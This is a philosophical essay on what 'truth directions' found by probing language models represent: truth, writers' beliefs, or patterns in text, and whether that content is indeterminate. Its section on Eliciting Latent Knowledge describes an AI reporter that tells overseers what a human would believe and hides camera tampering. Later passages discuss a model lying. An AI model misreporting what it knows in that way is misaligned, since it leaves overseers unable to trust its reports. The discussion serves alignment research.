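
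Their main evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, according to Goldstein and Levinstein. The model did equally well when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

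Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the model's activations for whether a square was empty or belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. When they edited the activations to change an opponent's square into the player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore uses its record of the board to predict moves. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, so it is reasonable to infer that training kept the record for this reason.

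The list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position on the board, so a model that works out the position from the list cannot be misled by it. Ordinary text can mislead a model because it doesn't determine the facts it describes, such as what causes ulcers in a medical textbook, and this difference matters for truth directions. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have fixed rules and clear standards of success that most text lacks, and they expect next-token training to produce such states only in limited domains.

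Goldstein and Levinstein cite a more general result from Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences produced by simple processes with hidden states. Each hidden state makes some symbols more likely than others. The models' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. So a model can learn about the unseen source of its data by learning to predict that data. But the source of human text includes both the facts and what the writers believed about them, and a model could learn to track either.

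Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their position in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog. They still base their case mainly on further training for accuracy, which they note has become more central to what models can do. They also still limit the argument from prediction to certain domains. They now give more weight to the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because its training was so unlike a human life. A truth direction might then represent some property that helps with prediction and only roughly matches truth.

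### Representing the world and representing truth

None of this yet shows that a model represents *truth*. A frog's signal can be correct or incorrect without being about truth, and a direction in Othello-GPT can represent that a square is empty without representing that any statement is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that states can be about things such as dogs or uranium, and they say they make no claim that models have any conception of truth or falsity. They also think philosophers' traditional worries about whether content is determinate are misguided, so they offer no method for choosing between truth and its close rivals. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have states that can be true or false, but such states need not represent truth.

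Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in computing its output. A truth direction could be such a tag. They also propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first criterion is accuracy. The tags should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Disputed claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't test this, because nobody can say what the right tag is. But on settled questions, truth coincides with several other properties, and Herrmann and Levinstein mention being accepted by scientists and being both true and easy to verify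 online.

Negated sentences cause errors in probes of a model's early layers, and they also caused errors in probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

The second condition, coherence, would catch such failures. If "Paris is in France" gets the tag "true", then "Paris is not in France" should get "false", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its tag. Researchers can test coherence even on claims whose truth they don't know. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but exactly one of "the number is even" and "the number is odd" should get "true".

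Herrmann and Levinstein think that too many other properties would pass a coherence test, including being believed by most Westerners. But majority belief isn't perfectly coherent. If 60% of people believe one statement and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. A direction for majority belief would then mark each statement as true and the two joined by "and" as false. This could in principle distinguish it from a direction for truth, but not on the uncontroversial facts that researchers usually test, because nearly everyone believes them.

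The third condition, uniformity, requires the same representation to work across different subjects. The evidence is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements about numbers also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but that some closely related kinds of statement seemed to have different directions. A direction that does work across subjects is unlikely to represent anything specific to numbers or Spanish. It more plausibly represents something about statements in general, which could be whether they are true or whether people believe them.

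The last condition is that the model uses the tag. If a researcher pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side, and the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it would be using the tag as a person uses a belief. Real cases are harder to judge because the right effect depends on what else the model is doing. A model trying to deceive somebody also needs accurate beliefs, but it will use them to produce false statements.

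### The argument step by step

Put together, these claims give an argument that a truth direction represents truth:

1. The position of an activation along the direction carries information about whether a statement is true, for statements on many subjects.
2. Later layers use this information to compute the model's output.
3. Training kept the direction and the later layers' use of it because the information improved the model's predictions or answers.
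4. The information that brought about this improvement was information about truth, and not about something that usually accompanies truth.
5. If training kept a state because it carried information about some condition, and the model uses the state for that information, then the state represents that condition.
6. Therefore, the direction represents truth.

The success of probes supports the first premise, at least in the middle layers and on simple statements. Steering experiments support the second for some directions, such as the one Marks and Tegmark found. The third follows from how gradient descent works, provided the direction helps with the task. The fifth is a version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, and anyone who rejects teleosemantics would reject it.

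The argument depends most on its fourth premise. For a model with further training, defenders of the premise can appeal to judges who reward accuracy. For next-token training, their best argument is probably that representing the facts would save capacity. Writers disagree with one another but live in the same world, so a model could keep one record of the facts and add notes on where particular groups of writers go wrong, instead of keeping a separate record of each group's beliefs. This argument is strong where mistakes are rare or vary between writers, but weak for cases like ulcers before 1980, when most medical writers made the same mistake and a record of the common belief would have predicted their text better than a record of the facts. Critics who think that the training text determines what counts as correct reject the fourth premise altogether.

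### Links that run through human testimony

Even the first premise is open to an objection. A model has learned about ulcers and Paris only from what people wrote, so its states might seem to be connected to human testimony but not to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that much human knowledge is also second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about the substance itself, not the books or teachers they learned of it from. Human culture depends on passing on information this way, and language models are part of the same process. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that cats caused people to write about cats, and this text shaped the model's activations, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the activations.

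This is a good reply to the claim that second-hand states cannot be about the world, and it works even when the testimony is false. The doctors who blamed stress for ulcers were still writing about ulcers, and anyone who learned the word from them could then have thoughts about ulcers, including mistaken ones.

Both sides can agree that the model's states are about ulcers and still disagree about whether a *truth* direction represents truth or writers' beliefs. The chain of testimony runs from the facts through the writers' beliefs to the model, so its existence favours neither reading.

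Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a state can represent something that did not cause it. Dennis Stampe's example was a barometer, whose reading represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. This answers the objection that representation requires a direct causal link, but it is hard to use as support for the view that the direction represents truth. In a language model, the writer's belief causes both the activation and the text that follows, so that text is the counterpart of the storm. This suggests the direction represents likely text.

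People who learn from testimony also have other contact with the world. Someone who has only heard about uranium has direct experience of other metals, and has often been able to check what people say against what they see. People also act on beliefs formed from testimony, and those actions can fail because the world is not as the speaker described it. During next-token training, a model's prediction fails only when the text continues differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their 2026 post that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They use testimony to show that a model can meet their first condition, carrying information about the world. Their second condition still requires training to select states because they carry that information.

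## The case that it represents writers' beliefs or patterns in text

Because next-token training scores predictions only against text, some philosophers conclude that a model's states are not about the world at all. Some of them think the states represent patterns in text, such as which words tend to appear together, while others think they represent what people believe.

Both accounts imply that the model trained on text from before 1980 was right about ulcers, but they differ when writers are insincere. Suppose all the text about a hair tonic comes from advertisers who know that it is useless, and the model's activation for "this tonic cures baldness" falls on the true side of the truth direction. That activation is correct if it represents a pattern in text, since more praise of the tonic will follow, but mistaken if it represents what the writers believe.

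### A different content for each stage of training

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, combines the two accounts. It starts from the premise that teleosemantics requires a suitable history of selection, a requirement that current language models have trouble meeting. The paper concludes that after next-token training alone, a model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear with which. It also concludes that further training shifts them towards representing human beliefs, which reach the model through text and people's judgements of its outputs.

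This division makes sense if content depends on what training rewards, because the reward changes between the two stages. The paper also argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without having states that are about the world, so the division doesn't imply that models understand nothing.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends the first account to both stages of training. It argues that a model learning to answer questions is still learning which tokens are likely to follow a question, so any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens. This seems wrong for training that uses human ratings. Raters can prefer an unusual answer to a common one, so a highly rated answer need not resemble the text the model learned from.

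### What a statistic of text might be

If a truth direction represents a pattern in text, that pattern would have to be more complicated than which words tend to occur together. "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" contain almost the same words, yet probes in the middle layers distinguish them. The direction might, for example, represent whether the text that follows is likely to agree with the statement.

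*What Should Embeddings Embed?* shows that the internal vectors of next-token predictors correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the text so far that keep everything useful for predicting the rest.

A coin gives a simple example. Suppose a sequence records the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

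(h + 1) / (n + 2).

After seven heads in ten tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or about 0.67. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so a predictor needs to keep only the number of heads and the number of tosses. But these numbers determine how probable each possible bias of the coin is, so a summary of the sequence also contains an estimate of the bias that produced it.

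An activation that is a statistic of text could therefore still represent something that shaped the text. To rule this out, defenders of the first account need a reason why the activation represents the statistic and not what shaped the text. They usually appeal to the tasks that models perform.

### Tasks made only of text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this appeal in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and later cuts off one speaker and answers in their place. Its replies may seem sensible, but Bender and Koller think it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

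Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a model trained only on text can escape this problem through structural correspondence, the map-like relation that also appears in Shea's theory. Such correspondences are easy to find. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models have similar activations for the names of similar colours. But people also use the names of similar colours in similar ways, so the activations may correspond to patterns in word use, and match the colours only because those patterns do.

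According to Williams, a correspondence gives an internal state content only if the system exploits that correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the match between those relations and the outside structure must help explain why the system succeeds at its task, so it matters what the task is.

If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but the news hardly spread, a model might go on answering "Warsaw". That answer would be a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams decides which task a model has by asking which successes its training reinforced. Next-token training reinforces probable text even when it is false, so a model with no other training has the task of predicting probable text. Further training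 on ratings for honesty or helpfulness can add the task of giving true answers.

Still, a model whose only task is to predict text could use a representation of the world to do it. Williams imagines one that contains a map of the actual capitals. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it looks up the right capital and then adjusts its answer towards the likely mistake. Another model might do equally well by relying directly on statistical links between the names of countries and cities.

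An experiment could distinguish these models, because the two structures don't match perfectly. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the actual capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps more. If the model was trained only to predict the next token, they should judge each change by how well the model predicts text rather than by how many true answers it gives.

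Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real coordinates, the models' answers about which country the city was in became much less accurate. This is evidence that the models use something connected with location. But the team scored the answers against geographical fact, even though neither model had been trained on human feedback. The team also didn't test a rival structure based on words.

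### Success at modelling the data

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, discuss an argument that applies even to models that represent the world. It concerns whether any of their states are beliefs:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations are not. Someone who falsely imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has.
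2. The internal states of a model with only next-token training are there to help it model its training data.
3. Such a state is therefore defective if it leads to the wrong probabilities for the next token, and not simply because it is false.
4. So none of these states is a belief.

This differs from saying that the states represent only text. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model might represent the world and the people who write about it. They add that a simpler, inaccurate picture of the world might be better than an accurate one for learning the data, and that a model using it would then be working as it should. The model from before 1980 could falsely represent stress as the cause of ulcers without any of its states being defective.

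That possibility fits badly with the teleosemantic approach described so far, on which a state's content is the condition under which it is correct. Hofweber and colleagues don't conclude that a state's content must be about text if the only standard for the state is how well it helps to predict text, though that inference is tempting.

They also limit the argument to models that have only learned to predict ordinary text. They think three other kinds of model may well have beliefs:

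- models whose further training rewards truthfulness;
- models that receive perceptual input, for example from a camera;
- models trained on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

They admit that the first case is open to doubt, since human feedback may connect a model only with what the raters believe.

Ordinary training text contradicts itself, so a model that gives both a statement and its negation a probability above 50% may be modelling the text faithfully. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence requirements don't generally apply to a model trained only to predict the next token. An incoherent direction would still be a poor candidate for representing truth, but its incoherence would not be a sign that the model had learned badly.

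### Whether the goal of training fixes the content of the parts

One reply, already suggested by Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution, is that the parts of a process need not represent its goal. Someone who earns money by predicting what tomorrow's newspaper will say about the weather might use a barometer and a note that the editor plays down storms before public holidays. Her pay depends only on what the paper prints, but the barometer still measures air pressure. If its needle sticks, the reading is wrong even if it happens to lead her to the right guess.

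This reply counters the general claim that a state cannot have truth as its standard if it serves some further goal. Animals' states serve further goals too. A rabbit that runs from every rustle may live longer than one that waits to be sure there is a fox, but its alarm is still false when there is no fox. If serving a further goal ruled out belief, that would also cast doubt on whether humans have beliefs.

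A narrower form of the objection remains, because a model's mistakes can help it predict text. The frog's mistakes never fed it, but when the pre-1980 model marks "stress causes ulcers" as true, the mistake helps it predict what doctors wrote next. If the forecaster adjusted her barometer after every wrong guess until it agreed with the newspaper, it would soon be implausible to say that it measured air pressure. Gradient descent can likewise adjust any part of a model to improve its predictions, so a truth direction could come to track what writers say instead of what is true.

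Although training rewards only the prediction of text, part of a model can still represent the facts if it is separate from the parts that correct for writers' mistakes. That claim is harder to defend if a single part combines the facts with the mistakes.

### The model as a tool

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a whole language model, when used as people use a map or a scientific model, represents a class of appropriate text. The norms that define this class come mainly from the model's makers, who choose the training texts and later adjust the model to behave as, for example, a helpful assistant. A user who takes its output as a direct description of the world is misusing it, like someone trying to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. Talking with a chatbot is instead a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how a conversation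 would go.

Ruyant gives three reasons, which he presents as debatable, for denying that language models represent the world directly. First, many tokens are not meaningful units. Some models, for example, split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Second, developers train the models on text rather than on measurements of the world. Third, developers call them language models rather than models of the world.

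None of these arguments settles what a truth direction represents. An activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, however the model divides the words. The reply about goals and parts also applies to the point about training on text, and the makers' name for the system is little evidence about its internal states. Ruyant's theory also isn't teleosemantic, because it rests on norms for using a tool rather than on what selection kept. Knowing that a map as a whole represents a city doesn't tell us what a particular symbol on it means.

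His answer also gives truth some role, because he includes factual constraints among those that determine which text is appropriate. For a chatbot whose makers want accurate answers, whether text is appropriate would depend at least partly on whether it is true.

### A connection borrowed from people

The second account is most plausible for models trained further on human ratings. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts the comparison with human testimony and identifies the difficulty as whether a model's functions can be directed at the world.

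Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that human ratings cannot give a model its own connection to the world. When a frog's signal is wrong, the frog itself goes hungry. When people rate a model's answers, the raters are the ones in contact with the world, and training adjusts the model to satisfy them. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives a numerical reward. The model's selection history is therefore connected to the world only through the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly maintains that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

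This is a strong argument against assuming that ratings select for truth. It doesn't quite establish that the model represents beliefs, and Cojocariu doesn't claim that it does. Cojocariu thinks that a real connection to the world requires the kind of encounters living things have with it, and that language models have no such encounters.

Another of Cojocariu's arguments is less convincing. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on text written on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, but the model still produces advice to step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself. But a settler who woke from a long sleep thinking she was still on Earth might give the same advice because of a false belief about her surroundings. States about the world can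 also be out of date, so the example doesn't show that the model's states are only about text.

Cojocariu would probably point to a difference in the causal connection. A fly controls the frog's detector while it is present, and the detector turns off when the fly disappears. Fires affected the model through what people wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states now. Yet a person at work can believe that her bicycle is in the shed, and go on believing it after someone steals the bicycle. Her belief is still about the bicycle, so content can't require constant control by the thing represented.

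### Reporting what is so or what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, draw a similar contrast between truth and belief because they want to find out what an AI system knows when people cannot check for themselves. In their example, an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor may need to keep track of the tampering to forecast the video correctly.

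The researchers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two quite different reporters could result:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's information about where the diamond is and puts it into terms that people use.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

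If tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there. But if people label all the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people were fooled in ten of 1,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator would agree with the labels in 990, and a perfect human simulator in all 1,000.

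Better labels help, but Christiano and colleagues argue that they don't guarantee a direct translator. Labels from the person who planned the tampering would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but one that searched for tampering as thoroughly as human concepts allow could still pass. AI assistants could then teach the labellers more about the world, but a reporter could imitate these better-informed people instead, and would go wrong only when the predictor relied on something that even they did not understand.

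A truth probe is in much the same position as the reporter, because researchers fit it to labels that people have supplied. A model could also contain one direction that follows truth and another that follows what people believe, so finding a direction for human belief would not show that the model lacks one for truth.

The comparison is limited because the camera's footage depends on what happens in the vault, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Keeping track of the diamond therefore helps the predictor a great deal. Facts mostly affect text through what writers believe, so representing a fact that every writer has got wrong helps a language model less.

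### What would count against each account

The text account can't be tested if its defenders count everything that helps prediction as a pattern in text. They have to name a particular pattern, such as whether the text that follows agrees with a claim. Suppose a model is given a statement that an advertiser knows the tonic is useless, followed by the advertisement itself. If the truth direction marks the advertisement's claims as false while the model correctly predicts more praise, the direction isn't tracking agreement in that text. Agreement with text in general wouldn't explain the result either if nearly everything written about the tonic is advertising. Williams's experiment would also count against the text account, for the activations tested, if moving them closer to the facts improved the model's prediction of text more than moving them closer to word statistics.

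The belief account has trouble with facts that nobody has considered. For example, 7,919 times 6,841 is 54,173,879, but probably no one has ever formed a belief about that. If a truth direction reliably separates correct products like this one from incorrect ones, it represents more than writers' beliefs. A defender could say that it represents what people would believe if they did the calculation carefully. In arithmetic, though, that is almost the same as what is true, so the belief account would barely differ from the truth account.

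Shared mistakes make a better test. If the pre-1980 model marked "stress causes ulcers" as false because other evidence in its training text pointed that way, that would be strong evidence against the belief account. Marking the statement as true would be less informative. A direction that represents writers' beliefs would do so, but a direction that represents truth might too, if the training text had led the model to the same mistake as the doctors.

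## The case that its content is indeterminate

Each account so far gives the truth direction a single content. Some philosophers who study simpler representations think this can be a mistake. In their view, nothing about a frog or its ancestors determines whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing", because both fit the signal's function equally well. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, calls this view indeterminacy realism. Applied to language models, it would mean that no fact settles whether a truth direction represents truth, writers' beliefs or likely text.

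On this view, a truth direction has no single content, so even someone who knew everything about a model's training and activations couldn't identify one. This is a stronger claim than saying nobody knows the answer yet.

### Functions open to more than one interpretation

The best-known example, from Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is a drinks machine built in the United States. A device inside it enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A worthless metal disc sometimes produces the same state, which everyone would call a mistake. The device could end up in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as an American quarter. The state would then be correct when someone inserted a quarter-balboa and a mistake when someone inserted an American quarter, although nothing inside the device had changed. Dennett attributes the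 difference to the purposes of the people who build, own and use the machine.

Dennett treats evolved creatures the same way, except that natural selection has no purposes that could settle what a state is for. When the evidence supports several interpretations of a state's function, he holds that "there is no fact of the matter" about the function, and so none about what the state means.

A language model can also serve different purposes with the same weights. A historian might want the pre-1980 model to imitate medical writing of the period, while a patient might want to know what causes ulcers. Marking "stress causes ulcers" as true would help the historian but mislead the patient. Grzankowski and colleagues, who deny that a new use alone gives a thing a new function, would say that only the training matters. But if the training suited both uses equally well, Dennett's conclusion would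 still follow.

Dennett's second example, which he adapts from Hilary Putnam, has no designer or user. A tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When they first meet acetylene, they call it glug too. They are mistaken if the word means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either reading. If they learned chemistry, they would have to choose a meaning, but their choice wouldn't show what they had meant before. Similarly, further training might teach a model to separate the causes of ulcers from medical opinion about them, without showing which of the two its truth direction represented earlier.

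Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy "unanswerable" but says he has no idea how much there is. A general argument that content can be indeterminate doesn't show that any particular state's content is indeterminate.

David Papineau once tied definite content to having beliefs and desires. In 1998, in a passage that Bergman quotes, he described animals without them as "cognitively too simple to have mental states with definite contents". A desire for ice cream aims at getting ice cream, whatever further benefits may follow. When it sends someone to the fridge, the belief that guides her is true if going there will get her ice cream. Frogs seem to have no such desires, so nothing determines whether the aim of snapping at a fly is to catch it, swallow it or digest it.

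In *Is Representation Rife?* (2003), Papineau was no longer sure that only desires could fix an aim, but he still thought the frog's signal had no single content. It meant "fly" relative to the system that catches prey, and "source of nutrients" relative to the larger system that also digests it. By 2016, in *Teleosemantics*, he had given up this view too. We can explain how a frog fills its stomach in two parts, catching and swallowing, without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we explain how catching works. Papineau concluded that the signal belongs to the prey-catching system, whose own function is to catch flying insects, and that it represents a flying insect.

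A model trained only to predict the next token has no obvious desires, so the content of its truth direction would be indeterminate on Papineau's 1998 view. His later view would require finding the smallest system the direction belongs to and identifying that system's own job. Researchers can do this for the frog from its anatomy and behaviour, but for a language model they would have to trace the later computations.

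### Several contents at once

Papineau's retreat leaves Bergman as the view's main defender. Bergman's first paper compares the frog's signal with vague words such as "bald". No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but the word is still useful, and applying it to a man with a full head of hair would be plainly wrong. Similarly, the frog's signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", but nobody thinks it means "distant helicopter". Bergman imagines a sentence that is indeterminate in the same way, and points out that a talking frog could still use it to plan a meal.

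His positive argument starts from philosophers' disagreement about the frog. To test a theory of content, they need cases where they agree on the right answer, and neither intuition nor the explanatory uses of content has settled this one. "Food" makes better sense of what the frog does, while "small, dark, moving thing" fits better with what it can tell apart. Bergman's explanation is that each side has identified a real standard that the signal can meet or fail to meet, because each condition helped to explain the success of ancestral frogs. He suggests that the signal has all of these contents, and that philosophers are arguing only about which to call "the" content.

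Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls such a set of contents an indeterminacy profile, and proposes two tests for any theory that allows them:

- **Theoretical adequacy.** The theory must account for the work that content is supposed to do. Content sets a standard of correctness, makes sense of behaviour and specifies what a state carries information about.
- **Extensional adequacy.** The theory must account for the contents that people actually ascribe to particular states.

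Bergman thinks the frog's profile passes the first test because its members are compatible. A signal caused by a passing pellet is partly correct, because there is a speck, and partly wrong, because there is no insect. The profile would fail if it contained both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect", because no signal could carry information about both. A profile has an advantage on the second test because it explains why competent observers ascribe different contents to the same signal. Each ascribes the part that suits what they want to explain.

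The second paper also gives up much of the comparison with vagueness. Suppose "tall" had a profile of exact contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm". The list would need a first and a last member, which would give "tall" the sharp boundaries that it lacks. Making the profile indeterminate doesn't help, because a word with two overlapping profiles would have every content in either of them. Bergman prefers Millikan's explanation, in which people apply "tall" to whatever is usefully close to a clear case. "Usefully close" is itself vague, so it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for having any of the exact contents, whereas the frog's signal clearly meets the conditions for several.

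He concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon. The view therefore loses its most familiar example of harmless indeterminacy, and depends mainly on the argument from disagreement and on how well profiles can fill the role of content.

### Three statements

Suppose a truth direction's profile contains truth, writers' belief and "agreeing text is likely to follow". The table shows what this implies for three statements whose activations all fall on the true side.

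| Statement | True | Writers believe it | Agreeing text likely | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "Paris is in Australia" | No | No | No | Wrong |
| "Stress causes ulcers" (text from before 1980) | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |

On this view, the first two verdicts are as definite as on any other account, but there is no overall verdict for ulcers. Bergman's version adds that the activation is accurate about the doctors and their text but inaccurate about the disease.

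How often this happens depends on the profile. If it also contained "this is probable text", the activations for "a piano weighs more than a teaspoon" and many other truths too obvious for people to write down would be neither correct nor wrong. A defender would want to exclude that candidate, but needs a reason. Bergman has the same problem with the image on the frog's retina, and leaves it unsolved. The image meets the conditions of his basic theory, although almost nobody thinks the frog represents it.

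The candidates may also be less evenly matched than the frog's. Bergman suggests scoring each one on how reliably the state indicates it and how much sense the resulting behaviour makes if it holds. For the frog, the two scores favour different candidates, because the signal indicates specks more reliably than insects, but snapping makes more sense if the speck is an insect.

Suppose that 1,000 statements put a model's activations on the true side. Of these, 900 are true, and 980 are followed by text that agrees with them, including 890 of the true ones. Suppose too that the later layers respond by raising the probability of agreeing text, which improves the prediction only when such text follows. The activation then indicates agreement more reliably than truth, 98% of the time compared with 90%. Agreement also matches the response's success more closely, since the response improves the prediction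 in every case where agreeing text follows and in about 99% of the cases where the statement is true.

These numbers are invented, and a direction that put widely believed errors on the false side would be a better guide to truth. Bergman also uses the scores to describe a profile, and doesn't propose dropping the candidates that score worst. It is still harder to argue that truth belongs in the profile at all, because many successful predictions concern false statements, whereas an insect was there every time a snap fed a frog.

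### Content without a human name, and content as a convenience

Two other views also deny that the truth direction simply represents truth, belief or likely text, and both are easy to confuse with indeterminacy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states might have "alien" content, which would match no human concept. Suppose the most useful thing for prediction is a mixture of how widely writers accept a claim and how soon later text tends to correct it. The direction might represent that a statement scores above a certain level on this mixture. No human language has a word for that property, but "stress causes ulcers" either has it or doesn't, so the activation would be definitely right or wrong. A poor match with every human concept would therefore not be evidence of indeterminacy, since one unfamiliar property might fit very well.

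The other view is content pragmatism, which the philosopher Frances Egan defends. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) sketches a version that draws on Egan's work but may not match it exactly. In this version, brain states don't really have contents. Researchers ascribe contents to them as a "gloss" that helps explain what a creature can do, and the right gloss depends on what they want to explain. Similarly, someone checking a chatbot's medical advice might say that the truth direction represents truth, and a historian of medicine might say that it represents what doctors believed, but neither would be describing a further fact about the model.

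Neander objects that researchers' aims are themselves mental states with content, so a pragmatist who explains content by those aims leaves some content unexplained. This is a serious problem for pragmatism about all minds, but a less serious one for pragmatism about language models alone. As Neander recognises, someone can consistently hold that people's thoughts have real content but that the contents researchers ascribe to inner mechanisms aren't real. That person, like nearly everyone else, would still need to explain how people's thoughts have content.

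Neander's other replies apply more directly. An ecologist can call a worm a toad's prey without supposing that the toad represents it as prey. Similarly, a historian can use a truth direction as evidence of past medical opinion without supposing that it represents opinion, so different purposes need not produce rival contents. Neander also thinks that if good explanations still needed both of two ascriptions in the long run, it would be reasonable to conclude that both contents are real. That would bring pragmatism close to Bergman's view.

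### What the view explains and what it costs

Indeterminacy mainly explains why the dispute continues. Biologists have studied the frog for decades, and philosophers who accept the same facts about it still disagree, so the facts may leave the question open. The argument is weaker for truth directions, because researchers are still learning how they behave when truth, belief and likely text differ, and what in the model uses them. Here, people may disagree because they lack evidence that would settle the matter.

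Bergman limits indeterminacy to fairly simple states. A frog might learn to ignore specks that appear just after the pop of an air gun. If its signal meant "speck", learning would have made its representations worse, because the frog would now miss real specks. It seems better to say that the signal meant "fly" all along and that the frog has become better at spotting flies, although Bergman notes, crediting Peter Schulte, that the content might instead have changed. Bergman argues that when many kinds of evidence can produce a state, and many kinds of behaviour can follow from it, its content is whatever has to hold for all those uses to succeed. Human beliefs are like this, so their contents are determinate.

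A truth direction that works across many subjects and affects many kinds of answer would be more like a belief than like the frog's signal, so its content might be determinate, according to Bergman's argument. But the argument gives no reason to think that this content is truth. If every use of the direction served to predict text, the successful uses might all be cases where the following text agrees with the statement.

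The view also makes it harder to say that a model is mistaken. A patient in 1975 who believed that stress causes ulcers shared her doctor's opinion, but her belief was simply false. If the model's state is only wrong in one respect and right in another, the model hasn't made her mistake. Shared errors like this one are often those that people most want a model to avoid.

Indeterminacy is a bigger problem for someone who wants to say that a model is lying, because lying usually means asserting what one believes to be false. Suppose a model tells a user that Paris is in Australia while its activation for that statement falls on the false side. The activation is correct under all three candidates, but they differ on what it represents. It might represent that the statement is false, or only that writers reject it, and contradicting what writers believe is not lying. If no fact settles which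 of these it represents, then no fact settles whether the model lied, even in this very clear case.

Bergman's version avoids that result, since a state with all three contents represents the statement as false. But it can make the accusation too easy to justify. Suppose the activation for "this tonic cures baldness" falls on the true side only because the model is reading an advertisement and more praise will follow. On Bergman's version, the state would also represent that the tonic works, so a model that told the user the tonic was useless would be denying something it represented as true.

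## What next-token training selects for

The argument that a truth direction represents truth assumes that the direction improved the model's predictions because it carried information about truth, not about something that usually accompanies truth. This assumption is disputed, and whether it holds depends on how information about truth could lower the next-token loss. Such information might help predict text directly, or it might help only because writers usually believe what is true. In the second case, a direction that tracked writers' beliefs would have lowered the loss further.

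### Why a truth direction would help prediction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain why a truth direction might form. They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better.

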